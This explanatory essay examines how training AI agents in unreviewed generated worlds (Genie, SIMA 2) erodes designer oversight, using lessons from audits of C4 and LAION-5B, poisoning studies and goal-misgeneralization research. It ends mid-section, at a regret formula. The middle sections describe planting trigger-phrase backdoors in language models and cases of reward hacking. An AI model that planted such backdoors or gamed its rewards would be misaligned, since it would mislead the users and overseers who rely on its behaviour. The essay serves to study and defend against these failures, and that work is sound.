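# Loss of designer oversight when agents train in generated worlds that no one has reviewed

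## Agents, generated worlds and what their designers used to know

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as pressing keys in a video game, steering a robot or clicking through a website. Developers train many agents by placing them in an environment and rewarding good results. For decades, people built those environments, which included board games, simulators, video games and mock websites. AI systems can now generate environments on demand, either as interactive video or as software, and an agent can train in them even if no person has written or looked at them. Its designers then no longer know which situations it met, what earned it reward, or what it saw and read. Because training shapes both what an agent tries to do and how well it does it, they also know less about the agent.

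Developers generate worlds because they have too few in which to train agents. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its world generator Genie 2, it wrote that a lack of rich and varied training environments had traditionally held back general agents for 3D worlds. In *Genie 3*, a talk on the next version, Ball and Spencer (2025) described the aim as an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. No team could write that many environments by hand or review them all.

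### How an agent learns from an environment

Suppose a simulated warehouse robot has to carry a box to a loading bay. Its environment consists of the floor plan, the positions of the box and the bay, the rules for what happens when the robot moves or closes its gripper, and the task with its reward, which is 1 if the box reaches the bay and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run, from the start to the delivery or a time limit. At first the robot moves more or less at random and occasionally succeeds by luck. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's neural network so that the actions in high-reward episodes become more likely. After many thousands of episodes, the robot heads straight for the box.

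With only one floor plan the robot might simply memorize a route, so developers vary the worlds. Training then pushes up the average reward over all of them:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,w)}\big[R_w(\tau)\big]$$

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and *w* is a world drawn from *D*, the distribution that sets which worlds appear and how often. The episode τ is what happens when the agent acts in *w*, and *R_w* is the rule that assigns τ a reward. Apart from the agent's initial network and the learning algorithm, only *D*, the rules inside each *w*, and *R_w* shape the result.

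If every loading bay in *D* happens to have a yellow lamp above it, going to the bay and going to the lamp earn the same reward, and further training in those worlds won't separate the two goals. The agent may then skillfully chase lamps in a new building where the bays have none. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The person who drew the floor plans has a fair chance of noticing the lamps beforehand.

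### Two ways to generate a world

A world model is a neural network that predicts what comes next given an action. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), which takes a written description of a scene and lets the user move through it in real time, at 24 frames a second. The network produces each frame from the description, the frames so far and the user's latest action, without an explicit 3D model. If the user returns to a spot after a minute, the network has to infer from earlier frames what stood there. Small errors accumulate, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter put the limit at a few minutes of interaction, with a visual memory of about one minute. The user can also type in an event during the session, such as a change of weather or a new character.

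A conventional game engine stores objects, positions, collision rules and the state of the game, so a locked door stays locked until something changes the record (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). In a Genie world, whether the door is still locked depends on what the network predicts when the agent returns to it.

The other way is to have a language model write the world as a program, which an ordinary computer then runs. For the warehouse, this would be a file with the coordinates of the walls, a function for the gripper and a line that returns 1 when the box is inside the bay. OMNI-EPIC, a 2025 system by Faldor and colleagues, generates its environments as code, and so does Agent World Model, despite its name. The language model finishes writing the program before the agent takes a step, and anyone with the file and the same random seed can run the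 same world again.

An engineer can open that file, find the reward line, search for the word "lamp" and run tests. The obstacle is labor, since a language model can write programs much faster than a team can read them. A world model has no such file. Its rules are spread over the numbers in a neural network. The prompt is readable, but nothing in "a warehouse with a loading bay" suggests lamps. Recordings help more, although they cover only the actions the agent tried. If it never tried a side door, the recording doesn't show what was behind it, and that may not have been determined until the network had to draw it. Whether a system like Genie keeps a stable map inside is an open question; Popular AI notes that no public account of Genie 4's internal representation is good enough to settle it.

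### What a designer knows after building a world by hand

A designer who built the warehouse by hand knows what situations the robot can face, because they laid out the floors or wrote the rules for laying them out. They also know what each action does, what earns reward, and what content (signs, images, sounds and characters) the robot will come across. The two kinds of generated world take away different parts of this knowledge.

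| What the designer knew | World written as code | World from a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Readable for any single world; the mix across thousands of worlds stays unknown until someone measures it | The prompt fixes the theme, and the rest appears only as the agent moves |
| Rules | In the code, mistakes included | In no text; observers have to infer them from episodes, and they can drift within a session |
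| Rewards | In the code, if a function computes them; otherwise in the verdicts of a separate judge | Outside the world altogether, so something else has to judge the episode |
| Content | Searchable, as long as it sits in the program or its data files | Comes into being during the session and is gone unless someone records it |

The entry on rewards follows from how Genie works. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the consequences of the agent's actions. A developer who wants to train an agent there must get the reward from elsewhere, most obviously from another AI model that evaluates the video.

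Designers don't fully know even the worlds they build by hand. No level designer has seen an open-world game from every angle, and agents have found many loopholes in rewards that people wrote carefully. Many simulators also assemble their levels at random from hand-written rules, so nobody has seen most of the levels. But these worlds have an author and a specification. If a robot reacts oddly to a lamp, someone can open the level and check whether the lamp was supposed to be there. A world built from generated code still has a specification but no human author, and a world produced by a world model has neither.

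### SIMA 2: human-built games first, then Genie 3

Training an agent inside a learned model is an old idea, but the earlier models mostly imitated particular environments. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent for 3D virtual worlds, is the clearest published case of training in worlds from a general-purpose generator, though most of its training took place in environments that people had built.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that is a version of Google's Gemini model. It watches the screen as video and responds with key presses and mouse movements, with no access to the game's internal data. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games used under license, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the training data was recorded human play. For some recordings, one participant gave live instructions while another played, so that each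 instruction came before the action. Gemini models added further labels and, for a fairly small set of examples, the reasoning and dialogue that recordings of play lack.

Reinforcement learning came next, in the same ten environments. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. For most tasks, the team placed contractors at random points in a game and asked them what a player could do from there. It then discarded tasks that a person could not complete within the time limit. At this stage, the designers could in principle trace any reward back to a known game and starting point and a test that someone had written.

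In a separate set of experiments, which the team calls self-improvement, it removed people from the training process step by step. The first experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. A Gemini model served as the reward model, scoring the video of each attempt from 0 to 100 based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 counted as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the results agreed with human preferences on a small set of episodes. Over repeated rounds on a fixed list of tasks, the agent went from passing fewer than a quarter of them to passing all.

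The team then added a task setter, another Gemini model that looked at the current state of the game and gave the agent instructions, with more practice on skills where the agent scored poorly. The resulting agent progressed much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. No person picked the individual tasks in that run, but the game studio had built the world, and the team had told the task setter what kinds of skill to concentrate on.

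In the Genie 3 experiment, the world also came from an AI system. The team used Genie 3 environments with urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding the way to an object, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom in a natural scene. The agent attempted the urban tasks, the Gemini reward model scored the attempts, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks, which it had not trained on.

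The improvement in natural scenes is the more impressive result, because it means the agent learned something that was not specific to streets and shops. The size of the gains may be overstated, though, because they seem to be scores from the same reward model used in training, and the team mentions no human ratings of the Genie 3 episodes. In the main evaluation, five people rated each video when no automatic test was available. Some part of a 25-point gain could come from the agent learning what the reward model scores highly, and a test in natural scenes with the same reward model would not reveal that.

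The SIMA Team does not state how many Genie 3 worlds it used, who wrote the prompts for them, or whether anyone reviewed the worlds before training. The appendix covers skill categories and further examples from the games, but not these details. The worlds may still have been reviewed. Someone presumably decided which scenes were urban and which natural, and the lollipop task makes sense only in a shop that has a lollipop. The team also reports results task by task, so the set was probably small enough for a few people to check in an afternoon. But no step of the training required a review. The same loop would run on a million worlds, and a reader could not tell from the published account whether anyone had reviewed them.

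### Genie 4 and how far the practice has spread

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next model on October 27, 2026. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on November 18. Software developers got access the next day, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026).

Two of the changes affect what a designer can know. First, the model now generates sound along with the picture, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, advertises characters that speak with the user. An agent in such a world can hear sentences that no person wrote. Second, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a Gemini model breaks a complex prompt into smaller steps, watches the scene as it unfolds and revises the steps if the user intervenes. Events in the world then depend on a plan that a second AI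 system makes and changes during the session, so a record of the prompt would not include the plan.

Sessions are short. Gangwar wrote at launch that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, whereas Google DeepMind gives the limit as around a minute of continuous interaction. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that the older Genie 3 now runs longer in Google's public prototype, for up to three minutes. Google DeepMind also lists weaknesses that matter for training. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several edits. Interactions among several agents are hard to simulate, text is often legible only if it was in the description, and the model renders real places imperfectly. An agent that trains there will practice short tasks in a world whose details may change while it works.

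It is hard to establish how many agents train in generated worlds. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, May 2026) says that Genie has become a foundational research tool that lets agents learn in virtual settings, and that it helps the driverless-car company Waymo simulate roads, but it gives no figures. The Genie 4 page still lists, under future applications, worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, and it describes the robotics work as early exploration. The public record therefore contains one experiment with reported results and research use of unknown size, which falls well short of showing that most leading agents learn in generated worlds.

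Outside developers could not yet train agents in generated worlds on a large scale. The Chinese news report *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a price of about $6.05 per minute of video and, for the highest tier of customers, a cap of ten simultaneous sessions and 1,000 requests a day. If each request opens a one-minute session, that is less than 17 hours of experience a day for roughly $6,000, which is very little for reinforcement learning. Google presumably faces no such cap.

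According to the same report, Genie 4 works from a rolling window of recent frames and builds no lasting 3D scene, so a user cannot go back into a session once it has ended. If an agent picks up a strange habit in a Genie 4 world, anyone who later looks for the cause can only watch whatever someone recorded of the session.

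## What happened when web-scale training data went unread

Since the late 2010s, developers have trained language models, and later image models, on billions of web pages and pictures, far too many for any team to look through. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, observed that people who released such collections usually described how they had made them but not what they contained. Researchers found some problems only by auditing the collections after developers had already trained models on them. These audits are the nearest precedent for reviewing generated worlds, and they were possible because the data still existed.

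### C4 and its list of bad words

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, began as one month's snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers used automatic filters to remove material such as placeholder text, very short pages and non-English pages. The remaining 365 million documents contained 156 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Google trained T5 and other well-known language models on them. Two years after the snapshot, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published some of the first documentation of C4's contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined the web addresses, the text and, unusually, the text that the filters had removed.

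The largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require filing in a language other than English, so much of that text was probably machine translation, some of it made from scanned pages that software had misread. Another 34 million tokens came from US military websites. C4 also contained, word for word, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers for several text-generation benchmarks, so a model could do well on them by remembering the answers.

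One of the filters deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues produced a version of the corpus without this filter and compared the two. The filter had removed about 30 million documents, only 8% of the total but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The team then sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

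The list also removed text in some dialects of English far more often than in others. Using a model that estimates a text's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the filter had deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain because the dialect model was trained on tweets and may misclassify explicit pages as informal dialect. But a gap in this direction is expected, since the list includes words that some speakers use as insults and others use in ordinary speech. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents. Someone who had read only the description of C4 would have known about the word list but had little reason to suspect these effects.

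### Ten corpora on one machine

Elazar and colleagues made this kind of audit routine with software that counts and searches fast enough for a single large computer to get through ten collections totaling 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in two of the collections were exact copies of other documents. The largest collection contained an estimated 200 million email addresses. The team also looked for 82 benchmarks in four of the collections. Fifteen had at least 5% of their test examples in one of the four, and one benchmark appeared in full.

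Some of the oddest material turned up in checks of document length, without anyone reading for it. Document lengths should form a smooth curve, so a spike at one length suggests that a program generated the text from a template or cut it short. In a collection called The Pile, nearly 1% of the documents were mathematics exercises truncated to exactly 8,194 characters. This sort of check takes little effort, and the person running it doesn't need to know beforehand what is wrong.

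The Allen Institute for AI, where most of the team worked, was building its own corpus, Dolma, at the same time. The counts exposed bugs in the first version of Dolma's software for removing duplicates, and the builders could fix them before the corpus was finished, whereas the C4 audit came after C4 had been built.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery was in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to images with their captions, published by the nonprofit LAION. Developers had trained the popular image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse.

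Thiel couldn't look at the pictures because US law forbids most institutions to view such material, even for research. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes his method. He first took the links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a tool that compares a fingerprint, or hash, of each image with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view the material, verified the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for images similar to the verified ones and found related pictures that were not on any list of known abuse images.

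The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel considered the total a significant undercount. The lists of known images are incomplete, many links were dead, and a search that starts from what a classifier flags will miss whatever the classifier missed.

LAION had filtered for illegal material before publication, but its staff knew that the filters were imperfect. 404 Media reports that one engineer wrote in 2021 that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user flagged a suspicious entry and waited seven months for a reply. LAION withdrew its datasets as soon as the Stanford findings came out, but nobody could withdraw the models already trained on them. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) notes that an older version of Stable Diffusion was already on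 many people's own computers. It also reports that Google had trained its first Imagen model partly on a smaller LAION dataset, and decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit of that dataset found pornography, slurs and harmful stereotypes.

The cleaned version did not come out until August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million from two child protection organizations and with another list from Thiel. The lists produced 2,861 matches, presumably with some overlap, and LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and thinks that more than half of those links were already dead. The bound covers only what the organizations knew about by July 2024, so it doesn't contradict Thiel's view that the true number was higher.

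LAION also dropped about 65 million other entries that both its classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious, and a stricter edition leaves out 176 million. Removing so many entries also makes the 2,236 links to abuse images harder to pick out. If LAION had removed only those links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old list with the new one.

The clean-up depended on fingerprints of the images that LAION happened to have computed in early 2023 for an unrelated purpose, to detect whether someone had swapped the picture behind a link. LAION-5B holds only links, so by 2024 much of the original content was out of reach. The fingerprints let LAION search for images that it no longer had and was not allowed to look at.

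### How much a small amount of bad data matters

The 1,008 confirmed images amount to about one in six million. Thiel found that they probably had some influence on what the models produce, but not that they had changed it drastically. Better evidence of whether such a small share of the data can affect a model comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately plant bad data, a practice called poisoning.

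For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. These were meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

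Until then, most researchers had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, since an attacker would have to plant a lot of text to reach a fixed percentage of an enormous corpus. The results suggest that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the model learned the backdoor.

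Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened them.

More recent studies of whether poisoning survives later training have reached mixed conclusions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poison placed only in the pretraining data could persist through clean later training and affect an agent's actions. The effect was stronger in larger models (up to 4 billion parameters), and ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*,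 found the opposite trend with size. They planted a preference for one company over its competitor. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different things and measured them differently, so both may be right, and it would be a mistake to assume that scale either solves the problem or always makes it worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity also changes over the course of training.

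Outsiders can plant text in a corpus by adding it to other people's web pages. Graf and colleagues estimated that such text could survive crawling and standard filters in about 0.13% of crawled documents, which is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the large corpus they used for comparison.

The planted documents in these experiments all taught the same lesson. Accidental flaws in web data are rarely so consistent, because they come from millions of unconnected authors. A generator's flaws may be, because one system produces every world. If a generator put a yellow lamp above the loading bay in one warehouse out of 10,000, a training run with 2.5 million warehouses would contain 250 with the lamp. The number 250 has no special meaning here, since none of these studies planted anything in the worlds of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards for its own actions rather than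 by predicting text. But the studies do undermine the argument that a flaw is harmless because it appears in only a small percentage of the data.

### What filtering a corpus achieves

If small amounts can matter, the obvious response is to filter them out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could produce language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text. A program flagged the 8% to 10% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored nearly half of them. This agrees with Dodge and colleagues' finding that word lists catch a good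 deal of harmless text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of a test of the unwanted knowledge, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the material afterwards, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Post-training safeguards had failed more than ten times sooner. *Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that a decision about training data can have a more lasting effect than later corrections.

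The filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Many agents can search the web, so a gap in what they learned in training may not limit them for long.

O'Brien and colleagues point out another limit of filtering, which matters more for what an agent tries to do. Other teams had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful output. To reconcile this with the success of filtering for biology, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering suppresses precise facts, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which require no particular fact. They have not tested this directly. If they are right, removing bad worlds may do little to control an agent's goals, because a goal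 is much more like a propensity than like a fact about viruses.

Finer filters may reduce the collateral damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removed the unwanted capabilities with less harm to the others, and it became more effective as models grew. The paper also warns that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. Its experiments stop at about 7 billion parameters, far below the size of current leading models.

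### Where the comparison with generated worlds breaks down

All three audits came after the collection was finished, two of them years after. This precedent applies almost completely to generated worlds written as code. If a developer keeps the programs and their random seeds, an auditor can later count which objects appear, look for thousands of near-identical levels, or search every reward function for a newly discovered mistake. The tools that Elazar and colleagues built for text would need fairly little adaptation, because programs are text.

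Worlds generated by a world model can be searched afterward only if someone records the sessions. Storage is a weak reason not to record them. A million one-minute sessions come to nearly 17,000 hours of video. At about a gigabyte per hour, a common rate for compressed video, they would fill 17 terabytes, about half of what Elazar and colleagues processed on one machine. Searching the recordings is harder, because a search for "lamp" in video requires a model that recognizes lamps, and the model will sometimes be wrong. A recording also depends on which agent was in the world, unlike a web page, which is the same no matter who crawls it.

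An agent's training data in a generated world also changes during training, whereas C4 stayed the same while T5 learned from it. As the agent improves, it reaches places it couldn't reach before, and a task setter like SIMA 2's changes the mix of tasks. An audit of the first thousand sessions may therefore describe the last thousand poorly.

The fingerprint method that uncovered the abuse images also transfers badly to generated worlds. It finds copies of pictures that someone has already seen and reported, but a world model generates new frames every time, so even a clearly illegal one would usually match nothing on a list. Searching for exact duplicates has the same problem, because two generated warehouses can be the same in every way that matters to the agent and still differ in every file. Auditors of generated worlds therefore can't rely on exact matches, as auditors of corpora often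 could, and have to use similarity judgments and classifiers, which make mistakes.

In two respects generated worlds are easier to study than a crawl. An auditor can ask the generator for more. If a flaw occurs in a fraction *p* of worlds, the chance of missing it in *n* random samples is

$$(1-p)^n$$

and getting this below 5% takes about 3/*p* samples. For a flaw in one world out of 10,000, that is 30,000 worlds, which is feasible if the inspection is automatic. For something as rare as the confirmed images in LAION-5B, it would be about 17 million. Thiel found them because the dataset was a finite list that a classifier had already gone through from end to end, and a generator has no such list. An auditor can use prompts that make a suspected flaw more likely to appear, although this shows only that the generator can produce it and not how often the agent met it.

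The other advantage is that a developer can ask for altered versions of a generated world. Dodge and colleagues found that a language model trained on C4 associated Jewish people with positive statements more often than it did Arab people, and that the text in C4 leaned the same way. They could not show that the text caused the model's associations, because that would have required training a second model on a copy of C4 that differed only in this respect. With a generator, a developer can request the same warehouse with and without the lamp and watch where the agent goes. If the world is written in code, this means deleting a line. A world model may change other things along with the lamp, so someone has to check that the two versions otherwise match. Either way, the developer needs access to the generator that produced the training worlds, and companies replace these models within months.

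Some lessons from corpora apply despite these differences. A description of how worlds were made, such as a set of prompts, can't replace looking at the worlds, just as the description of C4 didn't show whose English was missing. Checks are most useful before training, or at least before release, as with Dolma and Imagen. Outsiders need access to the data to check it. All three audits covered public data, but the worlds in which companies train their agents are mostly private. Small traces stored at the time can allow searches that nobody had planned, as LAION's fingerprints did, which is a practical reason for keeping records beyond any formal duty to document. Whoever filters generated worlds should also keep a sample of the rejected ones, because the bias in C4's word list was visible only in the documents it had removed.

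## How an unnoticed regularity becomes an agent's goal

The lamp above every loading bay is an invented example, but researchers have watched agents make the same mistake in CoinRun, a video game whose levels are randomly assembled by a program. The character starts at the left edge of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and finishes by touching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and got no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents avoided obstacles as competently as before, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

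The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels, running to the right earned the same score as fetching the coin and seems to have been easier to learn. The levels differed in many ways, but this variety didn't help because it never moved the coin. When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

It is hard to say exactly what goal the original agents had. Even they missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. One part of the training method picks actions, and another estimates how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the team let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times, past the spot where its estimates were highest. An agent's "goal" is therefore shorthand for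 a pattern in its behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure in terms of behavior. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it has the abilities to do the intended task in the new situation but competently does something else.

### The reward is right and the worlds are at fault

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can look alike on video, because the agent does the wrong thing in both. Suppose the warehouse program has a bug and gives a reward of 1 whenever the gripper opens near the bay. A robot that keeps opening and closing its gripper there gets the maximum reward, whereas a robot that chases lamps gets none in a building without them. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that an agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. Scoring the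 failed episode with the training reward is therefore a simple way to tell the two apart. A high score means that the reward is at fault, and a low score suggests that the worlds are, unless the agent merely got stuck.

The two failures need different repairs, and fixing one won't fix the other. The reward function has to stop rewarding gripper movements, and the set of warehouses has to include bays without lamps.

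An agent can continue a learned behavior even when it observes that it is losing points. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner, although only visits to the correct spheres earned reward. The researchers then gave it a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed this one too, despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Nobody had designed the agent to fail this way. Its skill at getting around obstacles made the outcome worse, since a broken network would have wandered about and scored near zero.

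The check requires knowing how the training reward would have scored the episode, which sometimes nobody knows. Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If human raters had rarely scored answers to such questions, the model may have learned to be informative and wrongly applied that goal to them. If the raters had preferred informative answers even there, the reward was at fault. The paper does not settle which explanation is correct. A developer whose rewards come from an AI judge will face the same uncertainty unless they can still run the same judge on the failed episode.

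### Which regularities win

Any set of training worlds contains many regularities, and most of them never become goals. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for this to happen. The worlds must vary enough for the agent to become competent in new places, and some proxy must track the reward in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet. The first implies that training on more worlds can make this failure more likely. For example, a robot trained on a million floor plans may navigate a new building efficiently but go to the wrong place, whereas one trained on three gets lost.

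The proxy also has to be easy for the agent to learn. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes a model's bias toward whichever of two correlated features is more readily available. A proxy can be easier to learn because it is visually simpler or because it comes up more often. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

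It is hard to predict which feature an agent will find easier. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often, even though the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

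Brown and Young also trained most of these agents on one object first and then on a different one. Throughout the second stage, the agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when it no longer earned them anything. If the second object shared a feature with the first, the agents learned much less about the new feature. For the warehouse, this suggests that a robot that has learned to follow lamps won't learn much about a painted sign from later worlds where the bay has both. The order of the worlds would then matter as well as the mix, and a developer who samples only the final worlds could miss why the robot follows lamps.

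Two researchers built a model with few parameters that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. This is encouraging, but the model requires a record of which objects earned reward at each stage and which others were present, and nobody has that record for unreviewed worlds.

These agents are all small networks in simple games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents, which learned through reinforcement learning to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools. This failure is more about when an agent uses a tool than about what it is trying to achieve, but the cause is similar, since a cue accompanied the right action in training without being a reason for it.

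### Regularities a generator could introduce

In CoinRun, people chose where the coin went, whereas a generator's regularities come from its training and from how developers use it. The evidence is stronger for some possible sources than for others.

The best evidence concerns the footage from which world models learn. Such footage often shows someone competent pursuing a purpose, so certain actions nearly always follow certain situations. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, studied the effect on world models with tasks such as Push-T, which involves pushing a block into a target position. In the expert recordings, a pusher that is far from the block heads toward it. A model trained on these recordings responded less to the action it received in such situations. At the extreme, a model like this predicts what the expert would have done:

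$$\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\approx\;\int T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi_E(a\mid s_t)\,da$$

Given the current situation *s_t* and the agent's action *a_t*, the model predicts the average of what really happens over the actions *a* that the expert π_E would take, regardless of the agent's own action. The model failed at Avoid-T, a task in which the agent must steer clear of the block using only familiar movements. Nam and colleagues found failures of this kind across several families of world models, on new tasks that recombined familiar situations and actions. Predictors that received the exact positions of objects instead of images also got worse, so poor vision doesn't fully explain the failures.

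This has been observed only for prediction and planning. Nam and colleagues did not train agents by reinforcement learning inside the models, so the consequences for such agents are inferred. If a warehouse model has learned from footage of workers walking to the bay, the scene may drift toward the bay even when the robot steers away, and the robot would earn some of its reward from that drift. A worse possibility is that world models are least reliable in the situations that would show which of two goals an agent has learned, because those situations combine familiar things in ways the footage rarely shows.

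Narrow prompts are another likely source of regularities. This is an inference, and no published experiment seems to have examined it. A prompt fixes a few features, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever usually accompanies them. If every prompt asks for "a warehouse with a loading bay" and most bays in the training footage have lamps, nearly every generated bay will have one. Asking for unusual combinations may help less than expected. Nam and colleagues point to earlier work in which text-to-image models did worse as prompts combined a larger number of familiar concepts.

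World models also end every episode early, after about a minute for Genie 4. Shah and colleagues studied the effect of short episodes in a small grid world where apples raised the score, monsters lowered it and shields gave protection. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period without monsters and did not make this mistake. It is unknown whether one-minute sessions have a similar effect on agents like SIMA 2. An obvious test would be a task whose demands change in the tenth minute.

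Finally, developers use one model family in several roles, as the SIMA Team did with Gemini. *RoboScape-R* (2025), a method for training robots, goes further by using world models to supply both the worlds and much of the reward. One model draws a picture of the completed task from the starting image and the instruction, another produces each new frame as the robot acts, and part of the reward is the similarity between the current frame and the picture. The harm from this practice is inferred. If both models habitually draw a lamp over the bay, for example, a robot could raise its score by getting a lamp into view. The reward itself would then be wrong, and the remedies for goal misgeneralization rely on correct rewards.

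### How rare a corrective world can be

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many worlds have to separate the proxy from the goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, approached it mathematically. Let *V^R*(π; *w*) be the average reward that an agent π earns in world *w* under the intended goal *R*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is the gap between this and the best anyone could do there:

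$$G^R(\pi;w)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';w)-V^R(\pi;w)$$

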